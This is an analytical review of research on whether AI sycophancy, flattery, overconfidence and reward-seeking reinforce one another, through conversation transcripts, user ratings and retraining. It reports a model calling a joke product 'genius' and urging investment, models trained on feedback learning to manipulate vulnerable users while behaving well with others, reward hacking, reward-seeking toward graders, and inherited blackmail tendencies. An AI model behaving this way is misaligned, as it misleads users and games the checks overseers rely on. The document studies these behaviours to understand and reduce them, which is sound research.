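If earlier replies reinforce later ones, sycophancy should become more common as a conversation goes on. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in five-reply conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for a particular answer. The share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 94% of the failures that the judge cited came after the first reply.

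The 94% is less striking than it looks, because failures spread evenly over the five replies would put 80% of them after the first. The most common failure, giving up a supported position under pressure, can also happen only after the model has stated a position. Most importantly, the user kept adding pressure, so the later failures may be reactions to the user and have little to do with the model's own earlier words.

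This benchmark covers flattery under a separate rule that praise and blame must be proportionate. Researchers could therefore use such conversations to check whether unearned praise in one reply comes before an unjustified concession in the next. Pulipaka and colleagues did not report this check.

A model can also drift without a human user. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Llama 2 70B moved away from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself. But the model may drift because its instructions lose influence, rather than because its behaviours reinforce each other. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) explains that the developer's opening instructions make up a smaller share of the transcript as it grows, and that the model may give them less and less weight. Each undesired behaviour could then return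 independently of the others.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers evidence against strong momentum. The researchers found a direction in the activations that runs from the usual assistant character to very different ones, such as a hermit or a ghost. They tracked three open models' positions along it in conversations of up to 15 turns. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but for only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The researchers conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position.

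This does not rule out a loop, because the user's messages depend on the conversation so far. If the model has been drifting towards mysticism, the user's next message will probably be mystical too. That message will then predict the model's next reply, even if the model's drift caused both. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to keep the user's last message the same and change the model's earlier replies.

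Results from long programming sessions also suggest that changes in a model's behaviour sustain themselves only weakly. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that replacing the earlier conversation with a summary did not reliably return models to their usual assistant manner, but that a single reminder largely did. A strongly self-sustaining change should be harder to reverse. However, the study measured changes in identity and tone, and sycophancy may last longer.

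### Twelve symptoms over fifty steps

Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested a whole network of features, not just single links, in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, first posted in April 2025. One co-author, Borsboom, had proposed that symptoms of mental disorders cause one another. The team asked whether the same theory could describe features inside language models, without assuming that the models feel anything.

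They chose twelve symptoms of depression and mania, arranged as six pairs of opposites:

| Depression | Mania |
|---|---|
| Depressed mood | Manic mood |
| Low self-esteem | Grandiosity |
| Negativity bias | Positivity bias |
| Guilt | Lack of remorse |
| Risk-aversion | Risk-seeking |
| Self-harm | Hostility |

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the models' activations for sentences labelled with the symptoms they expressed. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns features without labels, but this one used the labels to assign a feature to each symptom. The researchers could then use these features to measure how strongly an answer expressed guilt, for example, and to steer a model towards guilt.

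They tested twelve models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, using 30 questions, five for each pair of symptoms. Some questions were direct, such as whether the model generally has low self-esteem. Others asked how it would react to criticism or choose between risky options. The experiment ran as follows:

1. At each step, the model answered all 30 questions. When answering one, it saw the other 29 with its answers from the previous step, in random order.
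2. For the first 25 steps, the researchers steered one feature, but only while the model answered the four questions closest to it.
3. For the next 25 steps, they stopped steering and let the process continue.

When answering a question, the model never saw its previous answer to that question, so it could not copy it. One step could influence the next only through the model's answers to other questions. The researchers first ran three preliminary steps with only the four steered questions, to make the chosen feature as active as possible before the others could respond.

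### Spread, persistence and cycles

The paper gives the most detail for Qwen3-32B. Steering one feature gradually activated others, mostly in the same column of the table. For example, a model steered towards depressed mood began to express guilt and low self-esteem, but much less mania. Many of these features stayed active during the 25 steps without steering.

Lee and colleagues then estimated which features caused which. Their algorithm adds a link from guilt to depressed mood, for example, if guilt at one step helps to predict depressed mood at the next after accounting for other features. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 resampled datasets and kept the links that appeared in at least 70% of them. The features formed two densely linked groups, one for depression and one for mania. The links within each group formed cycles, so a feature could influence itself through the others. Links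 between the groups were fewer, and mostly weak or negative.

The persistence is good evidence that text can carry a state forward after its trigger has gone, but weaker evidence that different symptoms sustain one another. Each pair of symptoms had five questions, so an answer about mood could take its tone from four earlier answers about mood, and depressed mood could persist even if guilt did not contribute to it.

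The spread may also have started before the transcript had any effect. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards sadness also changed its internal representation of anger. If steering towards depressed mood likewise activated guilt directly, the first steered answers would already have expressed both, and the transcript would have preserved a mixture that the steering created.

The estimated cycles also depend on the assumption that no hidden variable influences several of the features. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong and often hard to justify. A persona would be such a variable, so the analysis cannot rule one out.

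### How close is mania to sycophancy?

None of the twelve features is sycophancy, flattery, overconfidence or reward-seeking, though the mania group comes closest. Grandiosity is an inflated view of oneself, which may include too much certainty in one's answers. Positivity bias and risk-seeking would both lead a model to favour the houseplant plan. One of the 30 questions is about how the model would balance positive and negative feedback when giving a user its analysis, and a model with a positivity bias might well describe something like flattery.

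The match is poor in other ways. Flattery exaggerates the user's merits, while grandiosity would have the model exaggerate its own. The mania group also includes hostility, which is nearly the opposite of wanting to please. A model that apologises and gives up a correct answer under criticism looks more like the depression group, which includes guilt and low self-esteem. Since the two groups tended to suppress each other, the different forms of sycophancy might not all belong to one network.

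### Resistance to correction

A self-sustaining state should also be hard to correct. To test this, Lee and colleagues prepared two kinds of transcript. In one, several symptoms were active together, as at steps 25 and 50 of the main experiment. In the other, the answers to all 30 questions expressed mainly one symptom. Total feature activity was similar in both. They then added an instruction to answer normally, worded as an order, as a request to act like a normal AI agent, or as a promise of reward and a threat of punishment.

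The instruction usually worked when only one symptom was active. For example, a model might answer that it does not experience self-esteem. The instruction worked only partly when several symptoms were active, and a model might still describe itself as unworthy. This difference appeared with all three kinds of instruction.

In the main experiment, the features were more active in larger models at step 50, and the estimated links between the features were stronger and more numerous. Larger models followed the corrective instructions better overall, but having several active symptoms instead of one made correction harder for them. In most models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, a single symptom was harder to correct than several.

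In the resistance test, three of the largest models wrote all the transcripts, and the other nine read them as if they were their own. The test therefore measures how strongly a given text influences a model, whoever wrote it. It does not show whether each model got stuck because of its own words.

### A persona inferred afresh

A different mechanism could produce all of these results. At each step, the model might infer from the transcript what kind of character is speaking, and then answer as that character. Sad and guilty answers would suggest a depressed speaker, so the model would write more of them, which would support the same inference at the next step. The state would then persist even though no symptom acts directly on another.

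Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe such a process mathematically. Their model of how a language model judges whether a persona is speaking is based on Bayes' rule:

log odds of persona = log prior odds + log [P(transcript | persona) / P(transcript | no persona)]

Steering changes the first term on the right-hand side of the equation, and the transcript changes the second. To test the equation, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist, while steering the model by different amounts. The fitted equation predicted how often the model would answer as the persona, with a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and actual probabilities. Because the two effects add up, a slightly longer transcript or slightly stronger steering could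 suddenly change the model's behaviour.

A simplified version of their equation shows how persistence could arise in the experiment with 50 steps. Let p be the share of visible answers that fit a depressed persona, and let s be the effect of steering. Suppose the log odds that the model gives its next answers as that persona are:

log odds = −4 + 8p + s

Without steering, the share settles at about 2%. If steering adds 4 to the log odds, the share rises to 54% after one step, 99% after two and almost 100% after three. When the steering stops, s returns to 0, but the visible answers still fit the persona, so the log odds are −4 + 8, or 4. The share falls only to about 98% and stays there. The equation therefore produces hysteresis without any links between symptoms.

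Lee and colleagues reply that "persona" is too loose a term to give testable predictions. The criticism is fair for some uses of the word, but the equation above gives numerical predictions, and researchers can measure and steer persona directions in a model's activations.

They also answer the objection that the model is merely keeping its answers consistent in meaning. If it were, they argue, transcripts with a single symptom should be the hardest to correct, because they are the most consistent. The opposite happened in the larger models. This answers the consistency objection well, but it does not rule out a persona. Someone who expresses sadness, guilt and hopelessness is more recognisably depressed than someone who answers every question with guilt, so several symptoms together are stronger evidence of a character. A model that infers characters should therefore be harder to correct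 after reading them. Larger models are probably better at recognising characters, which would also explain the trend with size.

The set-up encourages this kind of inference too. Its instructions tell the model that it is an AI agent capable of subjective experience and ask it to describe that experience. The easiest way for a model to follow them is to adopt a character.

The re-inferred persona therefore explains the results at least as well as direct links between symptoms do. This is the mixed model, in which the persona is a shared cause of the answers and the answers then strengthen the persona. The experiment supports a loop through the transcript, but it does not show whether the loop runs directly from symptom to symptom or through a persona.

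The pattern of estimated effects could help distinguish a shared persona from direct links between features. If one persona carries all the influence within the mania group, every feature should affect the others in roughly the same proportions. Suppose an increase in grandiosity raises positivity bias by 0.2 and risk-seeking by 0.1 at the next step. An increase in manic mood that raises positivity bias by 0.4 should then raise risk-seeking by 0.2. Direct links could have any strengths, so large departures from this pattern would be evidence for them.

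### A test on sycophancy itself

A direct test would start from replies the model wrote itself, in conversations about claims it judges correctly under a neutral prompt. For the houseplant plan, researchers could take a reply that contains the compliment, the endorsement and the 95% forecast, and make three edited copies, each with one of these removed or corrected. Every copy would then continue with the same message from the user, such as a neutral request to check the costs, so that the user's reactions could not cause the differences.

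The researchers would score flattery, sycophancy and overconfidence separately in the next reply, preferably with different judges. To measure reward-seeking, they would need copies of the model that hold opposite beliefs about what graders reward, as in Højmark and colleagues' experiments. If removing the compliment made the model endorse the plan less often, this would be the first direct evidence that flattery leads to sycophancy.

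The experiment would have to be large because individual links may be weak. To detect a fall in endorsement from 55% to 50% by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 1,600 conversations for each version of the reply.

A change in endorsement could still come from a persona that the model infers from the compliment. To check, researchers could repeat the comparison while holding the persona fixed. *The Assistant Axis* describes a similar method, called activation capping, which keeps the activations from falling below a chosen level along a direction:

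h → h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the persona direction, with length 1, and τ is the minimum level. If h · v is already above τ, nothing changes. To hold a persona fixed, researchers would need a maximum as well as a minimum, and a direction for an eager-to-please character. If removing the compliment then no longer affected the endorsement, the compliment probably influences the endorsement through the persona. If it still did, the compliment might influence the endorsement directly, or the direction might capture only part of the persona.

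A second experiment could steer the model towards flattery for a few turns, then stop and test whether sycophancy and overconfidence persist. The researchers would keep the flattering replies in one copy of the transcript and replace them with neutral ones in another. They would have to restart the model from the text alone for each copy, because chat systems often store activations from earlier words, which could carry the effects of steering into later turns. If sycophancy and overconfidence persisted only when the flattering replies remained, those replies would be sustaining them. The researchers could then remove only the praise to see whether it was responsible.

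## The case for mutual reinforcement: loops through users and retraining

A slower loop could run through users and the training of later models. In the houseplant conversation, the user enjoys the compliment, clicks thumbs-up and comes back the next day. The company uses millions of such ratings to train its next model, which flatters and agrees more. Its users are even more pleased, and their ratings train the model after that.

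Flattery in one model could make the next one agree more, because a thumbs-up applies to the whole reply. Even if the user gave it for the compliment, training on it also makes the endorsement and the 95% forecast in that reply more likely. Users who get used to praise may also mark down replies without it, and those who dislike it may leave, so later ratings would favour flattery more strongly.

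### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its reply to a Reddit user who planned to sell excrement on a stick as a joke gift. The model called the idea "genius" and, according to the user, recommended investing $30,000 in it.

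OpenAI published two accounts of why an update made GPT‑4o more sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

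An invented example shows how adding a new signal can change which reply earns the higher reward. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.64. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

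The two accounts differ on whether using ratings was new. The first describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second describes it as an additional reward signal in this update. OpenAI may have used the ratings in some other way before. If so, earlier models had already learned from users' reactions, and the update may not have been the first pass around a loop.

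The update also changed ChatGPT's memory, which lets it use information from a person's earlier conversations. Memory could carry the effects of one flattering conversation into the next without any retraining. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the launch. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and this took about 24 hours. The old instructions had told the model to match the user's "vibe", but Willison notes that OpenAI later ruled this out as the cause.

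| Step in the loop | What OpenAI reported | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users like a more flattering model | The small test group seemed to like the update | Direct, but they may have liked something other than the flattery |
| Users give agreeable replies higher ratings | User feedback sometimes favours such replies | A statement without figures |
| The ratings enter training | The update added them as a reward signal | Direct |
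| The new model is more sycophantic | It was, and the ratings probably contributed | Direct for the increase, but OpenAI inferred the cause |
| The new model's ratings make the next one worse | OpenAI withdrew the update | None |

The episode therefore shows at most one pass through part of the loop. To measure how much the ratings contributed, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without them, and neither account reports such a comparison. Several behaviours did worsen together. OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. But these behaviours appeared in a single update, so one change in training could have produced them all.

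### Users who become more certain

A user's beliefs can also be part of a loop. Suppose the houseplant user is 60% sure the plan will work, and thinks the chatbot endorses 90% of good plans but only 30% of bad ones. Each endorsement triples the odds. The user is 82% sure after one endorsement and, if they treat a second as new evidence, 93% sure after that. But if the chatbot endorses every plan, its endorsements provide no information, and the user should still be only 60% sure.

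Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who follows Bayes' rule exactly and found that a sycophantic chatbot could still make this user confident in a false belief, so the effect doesn't require bad reasoning. Dohnány and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe a similar loop as a risk to mental health.

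*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies more highly and were more willing to use it again. This is evidence that sycophancy raises user ratings, a step in the loop for which OpenAI gave no figures.

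The loop also requires the model to agree more when the user is more certain. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested how different claims shift a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A user who insisted on a wrong answer influenced the models more than any other source tested, including a professor. Both halves of the loop therefore have some support, but from separate experiments, neither of which followed the same users and model through repeated rounds.

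This loop could prolong sycophancy and could add overconfidence if the model's stated confidence rises with the user's. It does not by itself explain why flattery would increase.

### Loops without retraining

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, by Alexander Pan and colleagues (2024), is the best-known early work on such loops at deployment. They had a model write Twitter posts and revise them to increase engagement, with its earlier posts still in view. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic. The model's weights did not change, so the loop ran through its outputs and their effects on the world. Testing the model on a fixed set of separate questions would not have revealed the problem.

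In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Jane Pan and colleagues had one language model repeatedly revise essays to raise the grades another model gave them. The grades rose, but people's opinions of the essays did not improve to match.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) added retraining in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate those users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behaved well with everyone else. A small trial that looks only at average ratings, like the one OpenAI ran, could easily miss this.

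These experiments show that optimising for feedback can produce reward hacking, but they do not show that flattery, agreement and overconfidence strengthen one another. In Williams and colleagues' study, the simulated users' reactions acted as a fixed reward signal, so the users did not come to want more flattery as the model changed.

### One reward for several behaviours

A fixed training signal is the strongest alternative explanation to a loop. If raters like praise, agreement and confidence, a single round of training on their ratings would increase all three, so the raters' preferences would be a common cause outside the model.

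The raters may not even need to like all three. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how a trait can spread through reinforcement learning when the reward ignores it. It uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe evolution. In the simplest case, training changes only how often a model gives each possible answer:

Δs̄ = Cov(w, s)

Here s measures how much of a trait an answer has, s̄ is the average of s over the model's answers, and w is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability. The trait becomes more common if answers that have it tend to gain probability, whatever the reason.

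Suppose a model gives 100 replies about business plans. Of these, 30 contain both praise and an endorsement, 10 contain only praise, 10 contain only an endorsement, and 50 contain neither. Raters reward only praise, and training doubles the weight of every reply that contains it. The four groups now have weights of 60, 20, 10 and 50. The share of replies containing praise rises from 40% to 57%, and the share containing an endorsement rises from 40% to 50%. If praise and endorsement had been unrelated at the start, the endorsement share would have stayed at 40%.

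The paper first tests this in a simple program that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depends on a hidden quality of each action. A trait positively correlated with this quality became more common, even though the reward did not include it, and a negatively correlated trait became rarer.

Hitchhiking can spread an existing correlation between behaviours, but it cannot explain where the correlation came from. In the example, the original replies may have combined praise with endorsement because of a persona, or because opening with praise made the model more likely to endorse the plan.

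A fixed reward can also produce growth that looks like a loop. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an equation for how quickly a behaviour spreads during reinforcement learning:

dL/dt ≈ 2κη g π(1 − π)

- L is the log odds that a reply shows the behaviour, and π is the share of replies that do.
- g is how much more reward those replies earn than the others, in standard deviations.
- κη is a constant that depends on the training method.

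The factor π(1 − π) appears because the model can learn only from replies it produces, and only by comparing those that show the behaviour with those that don't. The factor is about 0.01 when 1% of replies flatter and 0.16 when 20% do, so the log odds rise about 16 times as fast at 20%. Flattery can therefore spread faster and faster even if users' tastes never change. Beam's developers found that starting frequency and reward advantage together predicted changes in their model's behaviour better than starting frequency alone.

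### When sycophancy appears in training

If users' ratings were the main source of sycophancy, models should become sycophantic when developers train on preferences. Yao and colleagues checked this in 13 models from five open families, ranging from base models to finished assistants. They separated two quantities that a simple count of changed answers combines. The lead is how strongly the model prefers its own answer to the one the user suggests, in log odds. The push is how much the user's claim reduces that lead:

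push = lead before the claim − lead after the claim

The model switches to the user's answer only if the push from the user's claim is at least as large as the original answer's lead. A push of 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 5. A model can therefore change its answers less often because it is more certain, even if it gives the user's claim just as much weight.

Base models already deferred to claims in the prompt, and they gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Their ranking of sources mostly survived later training. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons between sources or wordings for each base model and its finished versions, on four sets of questions. The difference went in the same direction before and after later training in 196 of 200 cases. Users' ratings cannot be the origin of this kind of sycophancy, because base models have not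 been trained on them.

The results were different when users pushed back during a conversation. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, but the finished models abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user suggested a specific wrong answer in the second turn, the finished models switched to it 61% to 100% of the time overall.

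In the OLMo-2 family, the tendency to give in increased at every training stage. In Tülu-3, it was highest after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Preference training then reduced it, so ratings of Tülu-3's own replies cannot have created it.

The same study offers indirect evidence on overconfidence. Later training multiplied the models' leads by between two and twenty, while accuracy usually changed much less. The finished models typically gave their preferred answer a probability of 0.89 or more, but they were right much less often than that. Training can make models both more certain and more likely to give in to a user. But in Tülu-3, preference training made the model more certain and less likely to give in.

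### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

Training can make a model more sycophantic even when its data contains no obvious sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often the open model OLMo-3-7B abandoned a correct answer after the user objected. The rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the other.

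About half of the pairs came from two other models, with Qwen3-32B always writing the preferred reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. Developers use such pairs because the larger model usually writes better answers, but it was also 22.5 times as sycophantic. When the researchers trained on these pairs alone, the rate of sycophancy rose to 35%. When they swapped the labels to prefer the small model's replies, the rate fell to 0.6%.

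The researchers then trained 15 copies on replies from different pairs of models. They predicted each copy's sycophancy from:

ln(s_C / s_R)

Here s_C is the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the preferred replies, and s_R is that of the model that wrote the rejected replies. This ratio accounted for 76% of the variation between copies. DPO makes the trained model more like the first model and less like the second, including in ways that are hard to see in any single pair of replies.

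Training on the OLMo data made the model give in more, even though the data penalised endorsing false claims. When only one of the two replies endorsed a false claim from the user, it was the preferred reply just 10.6% of the time. Preferred replies also agreed with a view in the prompt slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% compared with 6.4%). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward model can learn that agreement is good from data in which preferred replies agree with users more often. The OLMo data had the opposite pattern, so this argument does not readily explain the result.

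Blank and colleagues could not remove the effect by filtering either. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs made little difference, and about 75,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs were enough to produce the full increase. The signal seems to be spread thinly across the data. However, they tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured only sycophantic agreement, so it is unclear whether flattery and overconfidence pass from model to model in the same way.

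This kind of transfer could produce a loop between releases without involving users. If a company uses its current model to write training data for the next model, the next model may inherit the current one's faults. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found something similar for different traits in Google's Gemini. Its tendencies to be confused about the date and to resort to blackmail in a contrived test came largely from the model that had written the training answers. Having another model write the answers to a small set of prompts removed both traits, but deleting those prompts did not.

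### Reward-seeking within one training run

Reward-seeking can also increase without a loop through users. Højmark and colleagues found that it grew during a single reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. Besides the broken promises, they tested minor preferences in programming style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference when it conflicted with that of users or developers. The model's choices between users' and developers' preferences changed much less, so it had not simply become more sensitive to everyone's preferences.

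A copy of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward-hack was also much more reward-seeking than the original. It shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. Reward hacking may have led to reward-seeking, or the same training may have strengthened both.

Varied training may favour reward-seeking. Suppose a run contains 1,000 kinds of task in equal numbers. A trick that works on only one kind can earn extra reward in a thousandth of the training, but working out what the grader rewards may help on all of them. *Physics of RL* presents a simplified mathematical model in which reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general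 framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. The researchers verified it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the same increase. Differences in the amount or variety of training might explain this, but the result means that reinforcement learning does not always make a model seek reward.

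If a model learns to seek reward, it could flatter, agree and sound certain wherever it predicts that the grader will reward doing so. These behaviours would then share an internal cause that came from a single training run.

### Evidence from successive releases

To tell a loop from a fixed signal, researchers need data from several releases. Let x_n be how far release n's sycophancy score is above what it would be without user ratings. Suppose the ratings add c points in every release, and a fraction k of the previous release's excess carries over because its users have come to prefer sycophantic replies:

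x_{n+1} = c + k x_n

If c is 10 and k is 0, every release is 10 points too sycophantic. If k is 0.5, the excess is also 10 points in the first release, but it rises to 15 in the second and 17.5 in the third, and eventually approaches 20. Measuring a single release would not distinguish the two cases.

Companies already collect some of the data needed to test for mutual reinforcement. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests that the company tracks across generations of models. These tests would have to score flattery, agreement and overconfidence separately. Researchers would also need to know how much weight each reward signal had and which models wrote the training data.

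Even a steady increase in sycophancy could have other causes. If each release continues training from the last, a fixed reward can keep increasing flattery. A new model may also inherit sycophancy from an older one that wrote its training data, or detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Figures from ordinary conversations can also change because people start using chatbots for different things. Willison quotes an Anthropic analysis of people seeking personal guidance, which found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. If a larger share of these conversations were about relationships, the overall rate would rise even with the same model.

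Measuring what users prefer would be more informative. After each release, a company could ask users to rate the same set of paired replies, where the two replies in each pair are identical except that one contains extra praise. The ratings are part of a loop if the preference for praise grows after users have spent time with a more flattering model, and a fixed signal if it stays the same. The company would also need to track people who stop using the product, since the average preference for praise could rise just because users who dislike it have left.

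A randomised trial could test mutual reinforcement directly. For several months, one group of users would use a model that flatters them, and another would use a model that gives the same answers without the praise. Both groups would then rate the same set of replies, and the researchers would train two copies of one starting model, each on one group's ratings. If the copy trained on the first group's ratings endorsed more false claims, flattery in one model would have increased sycophantic agreement in the next. If both copies endorsed false claims equally often, the trial would have found no sign that flattery increases agreement through users' ratings, at least over those months.

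## Do the behaviours share one internal direction?

If a single persona produces flattery, sycophancy, overconfidence and reward-seeking, one direction in the model's activations may drive all four. Researchers who extracted a direction for each behaviour would then find nearly the same one, and steering along any of them would change all four behaviours. But a persona could also act early in the network and activate several separate directions later, so finding separate directions would not rule out a shared cause.

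Mutual reinforcement is compatible with separate directions too. If the behaviours reinforce each other, steering a model towards flattery should also make it agree more, but only after it has written some praise that can influence its next words.

| Observation | One shared direction | Separate directions with a common cause upstream | Mutual reinforcement through the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the flattery and agreement directions | High | Can be low | Can be low |
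| Steer towards flattery and test agreement in an answer without praise | Agreement rises | No change | No change |
| Steer towards flattery and test agreement in an answer that follows praise | Agreement rises | No change | Agreement rises |

### Separate directions for flattery and agreement

The most direct evidence comes from Vennemeyer and colleagues, who extracted directions for flattery, sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement. They used nine sets of simple questions about arithmetic, translation and other facts. For the sum 18 − 12, the user's claim and the model's answer can combine in four ways:

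| | The model's answer is correct | The model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model agrees | User says 6, model says 6: genuine agreement | User says 5, model says 5: sycophantic agreement |
| The model disagrees | User says 5, model says 6: correct disagreement | User says 6, model says 5: incorrect disagreement |

The researchers added praise to some replies, regardless of whether the user was right. They introduced the user as a mathematics professor so that praise for a simple subtraction would be clearly excessive.

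For each of the nine sets of questions, they calculated a direction at every layer by subtracting the average activations for replies without the behaviour from the average for replies with it, using the activations at the end of each reply. They then took the main direction that the nine sets had in common.

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 30. The flattery direction's similarity to each agreement direction stayed below 0.2 at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

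The early layers seem to encode that the model is agreeing with the user, but not whether the user is right. In Llama 3.3 70B, a classifier that used early layers misclassified 42% of sycophantic agreements as genuine, compared with 7% when it used late layers.

The later split does not have to mean that the model has two unrelated kinds of agreement. Suppose each direction combines a part a for agreeing with the user and a part t for whether the answer is true, and that these parts are at right angles. Genuine agreement is then a + t and sycophantic agreement is a − t, so their similarity is:

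(|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²)

This equals 0.99 when t is 7% as long as a, and 0.07 when t is 93% as long. The agreement part could therefore stay the same while later layers add information about truth. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

The low similarity between the flattery and agreement directions is also compatible with a small shared part. If each direction were the sum of a shared part and a separate part twice as long, with all the parts at right angles, the similarity would be 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Two random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, positive or negative.

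### Steering one behaviour at a time

Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered three models along each direction and measured all three behaviours. The table shows the changes in sycophantic agreement and flattery, in percentage points averaged over layers.

| Model | Direction | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
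| Qwen3-30B | Flattery | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Flattery | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Flattery | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Flattery and agreement were nearly independent in the Qwen models. In Llama, steering towards flattery changed one of the two kinds of agreement about a fifth as much as it changed flattery.

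The experiment is less informative about whether the two kinds of agreement are independent. Before steering, the models agreed with essentially every correct claim and almost no wrong ones. Steering along a direction for agreeing with everyone would therefore also have raised sycophantic agreement and left genuine agreement at its maximum.

A harder set of questions about common misconceptions left more room for change. Subtracting the sycophantic-agreement direction reduced sycophantic agreement from 49.8% of answers to 45.3%, while genuine agreement only fell from 6.2% to 6.0%. Adding the genuine-agreement direction raised genuine agreement to 9.1% and sycophantic agreement by 0.9 points. These effects are small, but they suggest that the two kinds of agreement are partly separate.

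The comparison with flattery does not have this problem, because sycophantic agreement started near zero and could have risen. Its weakness is how the researchers measured praise. They had the model complete "you are" with a single adjective, then scored the adjective. The answers they used to measure agreement apparently did not follow any such praise. The results are good evidence against one shared direction, but they hardly test whether praise earlier in a reply makes the model agree more.

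The same applies to a test on longer conversations. Steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement made it give in to the user 0.26 turns earlier on average but did not change its praise score. However, the researchers scored praise by the same method, so they did not check whether the model's own replies became more flattering after it gave in.

### Why a single sycophancy vector can still work

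Other researchers have steered "sycophancy" as a whole with one vector. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain why this is compatible with their results. If the sycophantic examples contain both agreement and praise, the difference of means is roughly the sum of the agreement and praise directions. Adding this sum to the activations raises both behaviours even if the two directions are unrelated.

A sycophancy vector depends on the mix of behaviours in the examples used to compute it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found signs of this when they traced such a vector through pretraining. As the vector's direction changed, indirect sycophancy became steadily rarer in the steered replies, while emotional validation was rare throughout.

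### Traits as ingredients

Behaviours could also share some ingredients and differ in others. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, propose that a sycophancy direction is a weighted sum of directions for personality traits:

v_sycophancy ≈ Σ c_i v_i

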